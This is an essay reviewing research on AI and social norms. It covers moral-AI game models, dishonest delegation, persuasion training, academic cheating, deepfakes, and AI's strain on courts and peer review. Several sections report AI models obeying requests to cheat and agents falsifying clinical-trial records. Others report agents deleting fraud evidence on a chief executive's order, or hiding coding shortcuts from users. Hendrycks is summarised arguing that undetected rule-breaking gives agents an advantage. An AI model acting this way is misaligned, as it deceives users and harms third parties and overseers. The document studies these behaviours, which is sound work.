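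Suppose two traders do business each month, with a chance *d* of continuing to the next. If both are honest, each earns 3 a month. If one cheats, the cheat earns 5 that month, but the other never trusts them again and both earn 1 a month from then on. An honest trader expects to earn 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and a cheat expects 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty earns at least as much as cheating if *d* is at least one half. With an 80 per cent chance of another month, both traders have good reason to stay honest.

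A new AI tool might also upset the trade so thoroughly that a record of honesty becomes worthless. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a month, the probability that today's honesty will still matter next month is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and honesty still earns traders more over time than cheating. If the chance is 40 per cent, the probability falls to 48 per cent and cheating earns more. The traders' earnings this month are the same in both cases, so the expectation of upheaval is enough to end their cooperation before any new tool arrives.

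Rapid change also makes behaviour harder to interpret. People learn what to expect from each other through repeated dealings. If the terms of those dealings keep changing, a customer can't easily tell whether a supplier who starts sending vague, generic replies is cutting corners or just trying new software. Ordinary variation is less of a problem. For example, fishermen can agree on a rule for sharing a bad catch because they know roughly how much catches vary.

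A 40 per cent monthly chance of upheaval is extreme, and most people still use AI lightly. New tools can also help people cooperate, for example by making it easier to check whether a supplier delivered as promised. The argument therefore applies mainly to trades that AI keeps disrupting in ways people can't foresee.

### An AI that cannot cheat

One response is to build AI agents that won't break the rules. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what happens when people can choose such an agent to act for them. Pairs of strangers meet at random and play, once, the same prisoner's dilemma as the two firms choosing between testing and releasing. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction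 worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

A conditional cooperator who believes that the other person will cooperate with probability *q* expects to earn 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from cheating. Cooperating is better only if *q* is above one half. Selfish people always cheat, so cooperation without AI requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. If only 40 per cent are, everybody cheats and earns 1.

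In the next version of the model, each person chooses one of two AI agents, and the other side sees the choice. An unconstrained agent can cooperate or cheat, while a "moral AI" can only cooperate. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI prefers to cooperate too, because cooperating earns 6 and cheating earns 5. If a share *x* of the population are conditional cooperators and nobody has the moral AI yet, the first of them to adopt it can expect to earn 6*x*, compared with 1 when everyone cheats. Adopting it is therefore worthwhile when *x* is above one sixth, far below the one half that cooperation required before.

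Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because they earn 5 by cheating people who do. Some conditional cooperators also keep the unconstrained agent, which lets them cooperate with moral AIs and protect themselves from everyone else. The table shows the results of Ao and Wu's formulas for four populations. The payoffs leave out the extra satisfaction.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them who choose the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
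|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the moral AI raises both types' payoffs above the 1 they would have earned without it, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that higher-earning preferences gradually spread, so the share of conditional cooperators falls and fewer people want the moral AI. When that share reaches one sixth, nobody chooses the moral AI and everyone cheats again. Without the AI, a population that started with 40 per cent conditional cooperators would have kept that share, because both types would have earned the same.

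This process slows when people cannot always tell which AI a stranger uses. If they can tell only half the time, conditional cooperators stop choosing the moral AI when their share falls to one third, and the decline ends there. Making AI agents easier to identify would therefore increase both the initial benefit and the later damage.

The result can change if people can see the other side's AI and walk away, in which case each earns 0.5. In one stable outcome, everybody, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained agent would find no partners and earn 0.5 instead of 3. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then earn the same, so conditional cooperators stop becoming rarer. However, this depends on people expecting others to refuse. Other outcomes are also stable, and in some of them selfish people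 still earn more, even in a population with only 10 per cent conditional cooperators.

The model makes the moral AI unusually easy to exploit. People meet only once, so they can't build a reputation, and the agent can't retaliate. Preferences would also probably take years or generations to shift, by which time people would have replaced the agents many times. The result matters most to designers of AI agents for honest users, who would do well to let an agent turn down a deal with another that might cheat.

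### Would unscrupulous AI win anyway?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects restrained AI to lose out to less restrained AI. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law". It may rarely use them, but it will do better whenever breaking the law would be useful and unlikely to be detected. Hendrycks argues that natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents could meet these conditions if companies adapt them to different tasks, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever do best. Agents with weak constraints would then spread even if nobody wanted that outcome.

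Ao and Wu contrast their reasoning with that of Hendrycks, who sees constraints on an AI as a handicap from the start. In their model, a moral AI's constraints are an advantage, because other people can see them and respond by cooperating. The AI fails only because its success rewards those who exploit it, so on their account constrained agents could compete if they could avoid cheats. Hendrycks argues that someone must also change the incentives, and he proposes regulation, institutions that encourage cooperation, and careful design of the agents' motives.

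Hendrycks's argument is weakest where customers can see what they are buying. He uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and users abandoned Internet Explorer partly because of its reputation for being slow and insecure. Buyers could likewise drop an AI agent known for breaking the law, and selection would then favour restraint. But he also points out that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. An agent that broke rules unnoticed would keep its customers, and people who suspected their rivals of using one would have a reason to get one too.

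### Norms can form quickly too

A small change in expectations may start a norm as well as end one. In Research Live's *Tip the balance*, Damon Centola, who led the naming experiment, concluded from it that social norms are "remarkably flexible" and suggested that a few more people could be enough to rid an office of sexism. The groups of strangers in his experiment had quickly agreed on an initial name, although participants could see only their own partners' choices.

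For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, largely because they believed that the girls could not otherwise marry well. The political scientist Gerry Mackie described in 1996 how reformers formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, the practice was almost universal around 1890 and had practically disappeared among girls by 1919. Bicchieri argues that to abandon a norm, people must believe that others really dislike it and will really change, and the pledges gave families reason to believe both.

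Norms about AI could also form through pledges, as the norm against footbinding did, but two features of footbinding made that change easier. Once enough families had joined, a family gained nothing by breaking its pledge, whereas a student who breaks a pledge to write without AI still saves work. Neighbours could also see whether a girl's feet were bound. A pledge to disclose the use of AI is most likely to work in groups whose members see each other working, such as a laboratory or a small seminar, and much less likely to work in a course of 300 students who submit their essays online.

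## Does AI make people and organisations less honest?

Researchers have tested honesty more thoroughly than any other norm in studies of AI. Honesty suits experiments because a researcher who knows the true answer can see when somebody reports a false one. It is much harder to measure whether dishonesty lasts and spreads.

### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. Most used the die-roll task, a standard test of cheating whose results predict real behaviour such as fare dodging. Participants watch a die roll on a screen and earn one cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

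Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reports the rolls | What the participant does | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each number | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
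| A machine with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | 12 to 16% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid seeing themselves as cheats. A rule such as "if the die lands on 1, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets people cheat without spelling out the lie. The results were much the same when participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half chose to.

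Part of the fall in the last row may come from the dial. It had seven settings, and the researchers counted every setting except "maximise accuracy" as at least partial cheating, so anyone who moved it one notch no longer counted as honest. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in that group cheated as much as they could. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

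Companies often give software this kind of goal. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing service whose profit-maximising software urged drivers to move in order to create an artificial shortage and push up fares. The owners probably never told the software to deceive anybody.

### Who refuses to cheat?

People instruct chatbots in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from the machine than from the human. The researchers also ran a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. On average, they asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human assistants 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically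 significant difference.

Machine assistants were much more likely than human ones to comply with a request to cheat as much as possible. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42 per cent of people complied in the die-roll task, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the tax game, 26 per cent of people complied, and GPT-4 did so in 61 per cent of its responses. Most human assistants refused even though they would have earned a bonus for following instructions. If people delegate more often because machines are cheap, cheating could increase even if nobody's intentions get worse.

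Explicit prohibitions reduced cheating, but only in some forms. The researchers tried a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating in the die-roll task whichever message it received. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly continued unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's own message. A user who wants to cheat will not add that ban, and a company that added it automatically would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

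### Are newer models more honest?

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and some later results are encouraging. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models become more honest when they reason before answering, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. In dilemmas such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's analysis, when the truth would cost you a raise, models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time if they had to answer at once. They were more likely to choose it if they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

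The models' written reasoning does not fully explain the improvement. When another model read the reasoning without the final decision, it identified honest choices about 97 per cent of the time but did little better than chance on dishonest ones. Dishonest answers also changed more easily than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question. Yuan and colleagues suspect that honesty is the models' more stable default, and that reasoning gives them more chances to return to it.

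A model that chooses the honest answer to a dilemma may still act dishonestly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' stated willingness to take shortcuts with their behaviour on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, and found only a weak relationship, though the comparison covered few models. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by about three quarters. In 264 episodes of cheating by three of the models, the model clearly explained the problem to the user only 72 times.

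*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts AI agents under the kind of pressure that employees face. In one scenario an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model relabelled the other 25 patients' test results as "data entry errors" and overwrote them. Across 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules deliberately, while GPT-5.5 did so in 21 per cent of runs and Grok 4.20 in 63 per cent. When nine models were compared with their predecessors, the rate had fallen in five families and risen in four. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the agents, so these rates do not show how often agents falsify records in real offices.

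AI models also differ in whether they destroy evidence when a boss tells them to. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to protect a fictional bank's profits and obey its chief executive. The chief executive then asked them to delete messages from an employee who had uncovered fraud and was lying injured in the basement. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models did so every time and four never did. One of those four, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. The study used only this one scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test.

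The most capable models now do well at reporting a colleague who cheats openly, but less well at taking over work in which another model has cheated. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in small teams in which a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported it every time, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did so only 38 per cent of the time. The flagships' pass rate fell from 97 to 81 per cent when they had to take over work in which a weaker model had cheated, check it, repair it and tell the team.

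The near-universal compliance with requests to cheat that Köbis and colleagues found therefore no longer holds for the best models, but people who want help cheating can choose a different one. In one of their additional experiments, participants choosing between assistants based on past reports preferred the dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

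### Training AI to win customers and votes

A company might also make a model deceptive without asking for deception, by training it on whatever sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions, and one method also used the audience's comments. They told the models throughout to stay truthful.

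The table shows the results of training with comments. An untrained model facing itself would win 50 per cent of contests. El and Zou measured deception by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o in 88 of 100 sampled cases.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
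|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou's abstract gives relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute ones. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, alongside a 7.5-point gain in engagement, but remained under 5 per cent. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose by 14.0 per cent, or three or four more in every thousand pitches. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but in the paper's tables the two figures belong to versions of Llama trained by different methods.

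Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou gave the simulated people demographic profiles instead of biographies, misrepresentation still rose in sales, as did populist rhetoric in campaigns, but false claims in campaigns did not change on average.

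Simulated customers may also be easier to fool than real ones. They cannot return a faulty product, warn their friends or check a claim against what they know. El and Zou did show Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that buyers would keep rewarding a seller whose claims turned out to be false.

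*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger experiment with real people, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. It also found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, since the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Regulators and fact-checkers can punish a company for false claims, so a firm with a reputation to protect has much more reason than an anonymous account to accept a slightly less persuasive pitch.

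### Cheating in education

Universities are one of the few places where researchers can compare cheating before and after chatbots, because they already kept records of it. A June 2025 Guardian article, archived on News Sniffer as *Revealed*, collected figures from British universities. They proved 5.1 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before, and early figures for 2024–25 pointed to about 7.5. Proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students to 15.2. That fall is slightly larger than the rise in AI cheating, so students who would once have copied from the internet may have switched to AI.

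The number of proven cases also depends on what markers can detect. In 2023, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers written entirely by AI to the university's own online exams, and markers failed to flag 94 per cent of them. A university could therefore record fewer cases even if cheating increased.

Surveys avoid that problem but rely on students to report their own cheating honestly. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared American high schools before and after ChatGPT appeared and found that the share of students who admitted to cheating stayed about the same or fell slightly. The data from after ChatGPT's release were collected in the first months of 2023, when few teenagers had much experience with chatbots. *Generation AI*, Packback's January 2026 survey of nearly 700 college students, also found dishonesty in line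 with historical rates, but Packback sells software to colleges and has an interest in reassuring them.

Cheating was common before chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports that recorded misconduct at Ohio State University rose by 57 per cent between 2014 and 2018. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 47 per cent of 850 Harvard seniors said they had cheated, though ChatGPT had been available for part of their degree.

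Politis' *AI Cheating Rises Among Students as Universities Struggle to Adapt* reports on the largest recent study, which covers nearly 96,000 students at public universities. About four in ten used AI at least monthly, and an estimated one in ten used it to cheat. That is roughly 20 times the rate of proven cases at British universities in 2023–24, although the two figures come from different places and methods. Most students still appear to follow the rules. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* describes a study in which most students said they did.

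Universities' reactions also suggest that trust has weakened. According to AcademicJobs, Princeton University has moved towards supervised exams for the first time in over a century, after many students admitted in surveys to AI-related misconduct. Its honour code had relied on students to police themselves. Supervision may well reduce cheating, but it also shows students that the university no longer trusts them to be honest without it.

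Hidden use of AI is common at work too. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 per cent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Some of this breaks no rule, because many employers have no rules on AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. A norm of disclosure will be hard to establish if following it makes people less trusted.

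### The liar's dividend

When people know that anyone can fake a recording, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in a 2019 article on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Companies can make the same claim. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

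*The Liar's Dividend* (2024) by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno is the main test of whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some then read a hypothetical false denial of this kind from the politician. The denial won back more support than an apology or silence, among both the politician's supporters and opponents. It worked against written reports but had little effect when people saw video of the scandal, and it did not lower participants' general trust in the media. The experiments took place before AI could produce convincing video cheaply, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

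Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt what is real. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that such warnings did not help people spot fake political videos but made them less likely to believe real ones. In the experiment reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), about 2,000 people in Britain watched versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more viewers unsure than fooled, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. AI can therefore damage trust in public information even if few people believe any particular fake.

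### Is the alarm about misinformation overstated?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that generative AI will change little because false information was never scarce. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot usually seek it out, so a larger supply does not create many more readers. More polished falsehoods also make little difference, since people could already produce convincing ones and mostly chose not to.

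Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports them. Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, such as those where candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. They estimated that most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year.

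Both counts include only material that somebody noticed, and come from a year when AI video was much less convincing than it is now. One fake can matter if it appears at the right moment. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but one close election isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the recording.

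Even if AI fakes rarely fool people, they could still help liars dismiss true evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Counting fakes does not measure how much people doubt true information. On present evidence, the fear that AI fakes will decide elections is overstated. Experiments give decent support for the liar's dividend, but it has seldom been measured outside them.

### From a dishonest choice to a weaker norm

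Participants in the die-roll experiments made a few private choices in one sitting, with no colleagues to imitate them. A ten-minute experiment can show that a dial makes cheating easier, but not whether people who use such dials for years would come to think that everyone cheats, the kind of belief that weakens a norm against cheating.

There is some evidence that people exposed to more rule-breaking are less honest themselves. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, ran a version of the die-roll task with young people in 23 countries. Participants lied more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. This does not prove that corruption made them dishonest, since dishonest people may also create corrupt institutions, but it makes a lasting erosion of honesty plausible.

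Delegation can also make people behave better. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe bargaining experiments in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, apparently because they had to commit to a strategy before anyone got angry. They consider it an open question how short experiments relate to long-run change in mixed populations of people and machines.

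Researchers can explore that link with models, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. In Ao and Wu's model, an AI that cannot cheat gradually makes cooperative people rarer, and the decline goes further if the AI's safeguards occasionally fail. A small chance to cheat makes the AI more attractive, so people keep using it when cooperative people are already scarce, and selfish people keep exploiting these users. Ao and Wu have no data on whether real people's preferences shift in this way.

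Better evidence would come from asking the same groups every year how many of their peers they think cheat and how many would mind if others did. Universities could run such surveys cheaply and compare courses that have moved to supervised exams with those that have not. If students' estimates of cheating kept rising while the amount they admitted to stayed flat, the norm against cheating would be in danger before this showed in misconduct figures.

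## Can courts, universities and other institutions absorb AI?

Courts, universities and scientific journals can cope with a good deal of dishonesty because part of their work is telling sound claims from false ones. To do this, their staff need enough knowledge to judge what people send them and enough time to read it. Critics of rapid deployment fear that AI could undermine both, either by replacing the human judgement that made people respect these institutions or by overloading them with more submissions than anyone can read.

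### The argument that AI hollows institutions out

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025; published in the UC Law Journal in 2026), the law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared rules and values of a field such as medicine, which hospitals and other organisations put into practice. In their account, an institution needs a purpose and a hierarchy of roles, so that people know who answers for a decision. It also needs expertise, which newcomers learn by working beside experienced people, and enough independence to use it. Its members must be able to see the rules, argue about them and slowly change them. Outsiders must believe in its competence, or they will stop accepting its decisions.

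The article then turns to AI's affordances, the uses that its design encourages. Hartzog and Silbey think AI encourages people to hand over tasks, accept its answers and deal with each other less. As Hendrix (2026) notes in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the harm they describe does not depend on anyone misusing the technology.

On this account, AI weakens expertise whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, staff stop practising the skill and no longer pass it on to their successors. If it is wrong, somebody has to spend time fixing the error, or it reaches the public.

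There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that after doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. In a working paper, the economist Johan Fourie predicts the same pattern for writing, with people producing better work with AI today but worse work without it later when generated text replaces the practice that forms judgement.

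The claim that the institution loses either way is much weaker. Suppose a tool saves an office ten minutes on each of 100 letters, and one letter contains a mistake that takes three hours to fix. The office still saves nearly 14 hours. Hartzog and Silbey do not estimate whether savings like these outweigh the lost skill. They also call AI's false statements mathematically inevitable, citing a news report on OpenAI's research, but OpenAI's own summary of that research says a model can avoid them by declining to answer when unsure.

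Hartzog and Silbey's argument also relies on the claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas, which is now out of date. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had found, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of what computers can approximate. Aaronson writes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found a bizarre and completely new construction in it but could not read the paper without AI help. Hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. The results therefore undermine Hartzog and Silbey's view of what machines can do more than their worry about how knowledge passes between people.

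They also argue that AI lets institutions make decisions without people reasoning through them. They imagine a taxpayer who receives a $100,000 bill that an AI system calculated and nobody at the tax office can explain. The taxpayer cannot contest the reasons without knowing them, and the office has no occasion to notice that its rule is bad. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used risk-scoring software and wrongly accused roughly 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was one of several failures, and a parliamentary inquiry also blamed harsh legislation and judges who had upheld it.

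Hartzog and Silbey also argue that a machine has no stake in the outcome and will not defy a superior as a whistleblower does. But some of the models in Rivasseau's test refused to delete evidence when the chief executive told them to.

The last harm is isolation, the one for which the article relies most on argument rather than evidence. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for colleagues. Of these, 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy, which is evidence against bad work more than against AI. In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025, the people who chose to use a chatbot most were also the loneliest, but lonely people may use chatbots more. To link isolation to the decline of democracy, Hartzog and Silbey draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found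 Americans withdrawing from community life from about the 1960s, long before chatbots.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, his main objection is that they never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to compare it with courts and universities as they ought to be, though real ones often fall short.

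How useful a legal chatbot is depends heavily on what help people would otherwise have. In a 2015 study of American state courts, the National Center for State Courts found that both sides had a lawyer in only 24 per cent of civil cases. A tenant facing eviction often has to choose between a chatbot and no help at all, and a chatbot that makes mistakes compares better with no help than with a competent lawyer.

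Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks the objection is fair but somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions bind people together as well as what they produce. He suggests that Perlman weighs ordinary costs and benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey think the possible loss is grave and irreversible enough to justify precaution. He also discloses that Perlman drafted his reply with Claude's help. Horwitz himself questions how far AI is the cause, since trust in institutions and respect for their rules were already falling, and he calls AI an accelerant on a house that was already burning. Gallup polling supports him. The share of Americans with high confidence in higher education fell from 57 per cent in 2015 to 36 per cent in mid-2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared.

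Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises Hartzog and Silbey's article but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the gap between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, which include local action and bans on a few practices such as facial recognition surveillance. They also discuss building separate tools for particular institutions. If such tools can be made safe, AI is not inherently fatal to institutions, and the useful work is finding out which tools do harm. The evidence supports Hartzog and Silbey on unexplained official decisions and, more tentatively, on fading skills, but not on their broader claim that AI destroys institutions.

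### When writing stops being work

Hollowing out would probably take years, but within a week an office can receive more submissions than it has time to read. Many institutions rely, often without having planned to, on the effort of writing a submission to limit how many they receive. Writing a grant application or a legal complaint without AI takes days, so most people do it only if they think they have a chance. AI has now nearly eliminated that effort for some kinds of writing. For example, TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reports that Perlman had Claude Fable 5 write a law review article from a prompt in less than an hour.

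Suppose an office can read 120 applications a week. It receives 100, of which 80 are strong, and reads them all. Then AI cuts the time it takes to write an application to a few minutes, and 400 arrive each week, including the same 80 strong ones. If the office reads 120 at random, it will find about 24 of the strong ones. If it reads them in order of arrival, its backlog grows by 280 a week, and after ten weeks a new applicant waits more than 23 weeks.

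The office could use AI to sort the applications. The table shows what happens when weak applicants learn to write what the screener selects for, assuming that it picks out 90 per cent of the strong applications.

| Situation | Received | Read by staff | Strong ones among those read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes days | 100 | All 100 | 80 |
| Writing takes minutes, no screening | 400 | 120 at random | 24 |
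| Screener also passes 10% of weak applications | 400 | All 104 that pass | 72 |
| Screener also passes 40% of weak applications | 400 | 120 of the 200 that pass | 43 |

Screening works well until applicants adapt to it. The office could also make applying harder again by charging a fee or requiring an interview, or it could limit how often each person may apply. Those measures turn away some good applicants too, and not every institution has the right to use them.

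### Courts

Courts must deal with whatever people lawfully file. Between 2000 and 2019, people without lawyers, many of them prisoners, brought 27 per cent of civil cases in US federal courts. Chatbots now let anyone produce a long, confident-sounding brief, which a judge or an opponent has to check.

The most visible problem so far is invented case law in court filings. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of rulings worldwide that deal with such inventions. It contained more than 500 by November 2025. In one English case that the High Court considered in June 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated.

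These rulings are a tiny fraction of all litigation. Judges have become more alert, which makes the problem appear to grow faster than it has, though the list also leaves out cases that nobody noticed. The list does not measure whether people now sue more often. To measure that, researchers would need to track the share of cases brought without a lawyer, excluding those brought by prisoners, and compare the kinds of dispute where a chatbot helps a lot with the kinds where it helps little.

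Courts have imposed harsher penalties because modest ones did not work. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, noting that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment were enough. Lawyers can also lose their licences, but a fine does little to deter a litigant who has no money. According to Zvi's *AI #161 Part 1*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court lets people use AI in filings without disclosing it but holds them fully responsible for the contents.

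Overload can also hollow out courts if judges with too much to read hand some of it to AI. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff members had used AI to draft the rulings.

### STOC and peer review

Peer review depends on experts reading each other's work, usually unpaid. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In its explanation of the rules for 2027, STOC's programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600. On 3 November 2026, the day after the deadline, the public list of submissions had 1,665 papers. At three reviews per paper, that would be about 50 reviews for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with 24 at the old volume, although outside reviewers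 do some of the work.

AI is the most likely reason for the jump. STOC's submissions had been flat before that, and other conferences grew at the same time. Submissions rose 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, a large AI conference, they rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

The committee also worried about the quality of the papers. Authors can now use AI to make progress on an important problem without understanding it, which leaves them unable to explain the result to an audience or say why it matters. Researchers in the field used to hold back weak papers because they knew STOC's standards, but newcomers might not know them. STOC's call for papers sets out the response, which the committee describes as experimental.

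| Rule for 2027 | What the committee hopes it will do |
|---|---|
| No one may be an author of more than five submissions | Hold down the volume |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Make authors stand behind their work, and make conflicts of interest easier to avoid |
| Authors post every paper publicly | Discourage unfinished drafts, and let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality |
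| Authors record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper | Show that they understand it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use | Gain the benefits without replacing human judgement |

The limit of five cannot stop growth that comes from new authors, which may be why the list still exceeded the committee's forecast. For 2027, ICLR allows most authors to submit up to 20 papers, but people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field may submit only one. This limits the load on reviewers, but some newcomers will have two good papers and be able to submit only one of them.

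Showing reviewers the authors' names has a similar drawback. In an experiment at a 2017 computer science conference, reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, with odds about 1.6 times as high. If reviewers can no longer judge much from the effort behind a paper, they may rely more on reputation, which would disadvantage young researchers.

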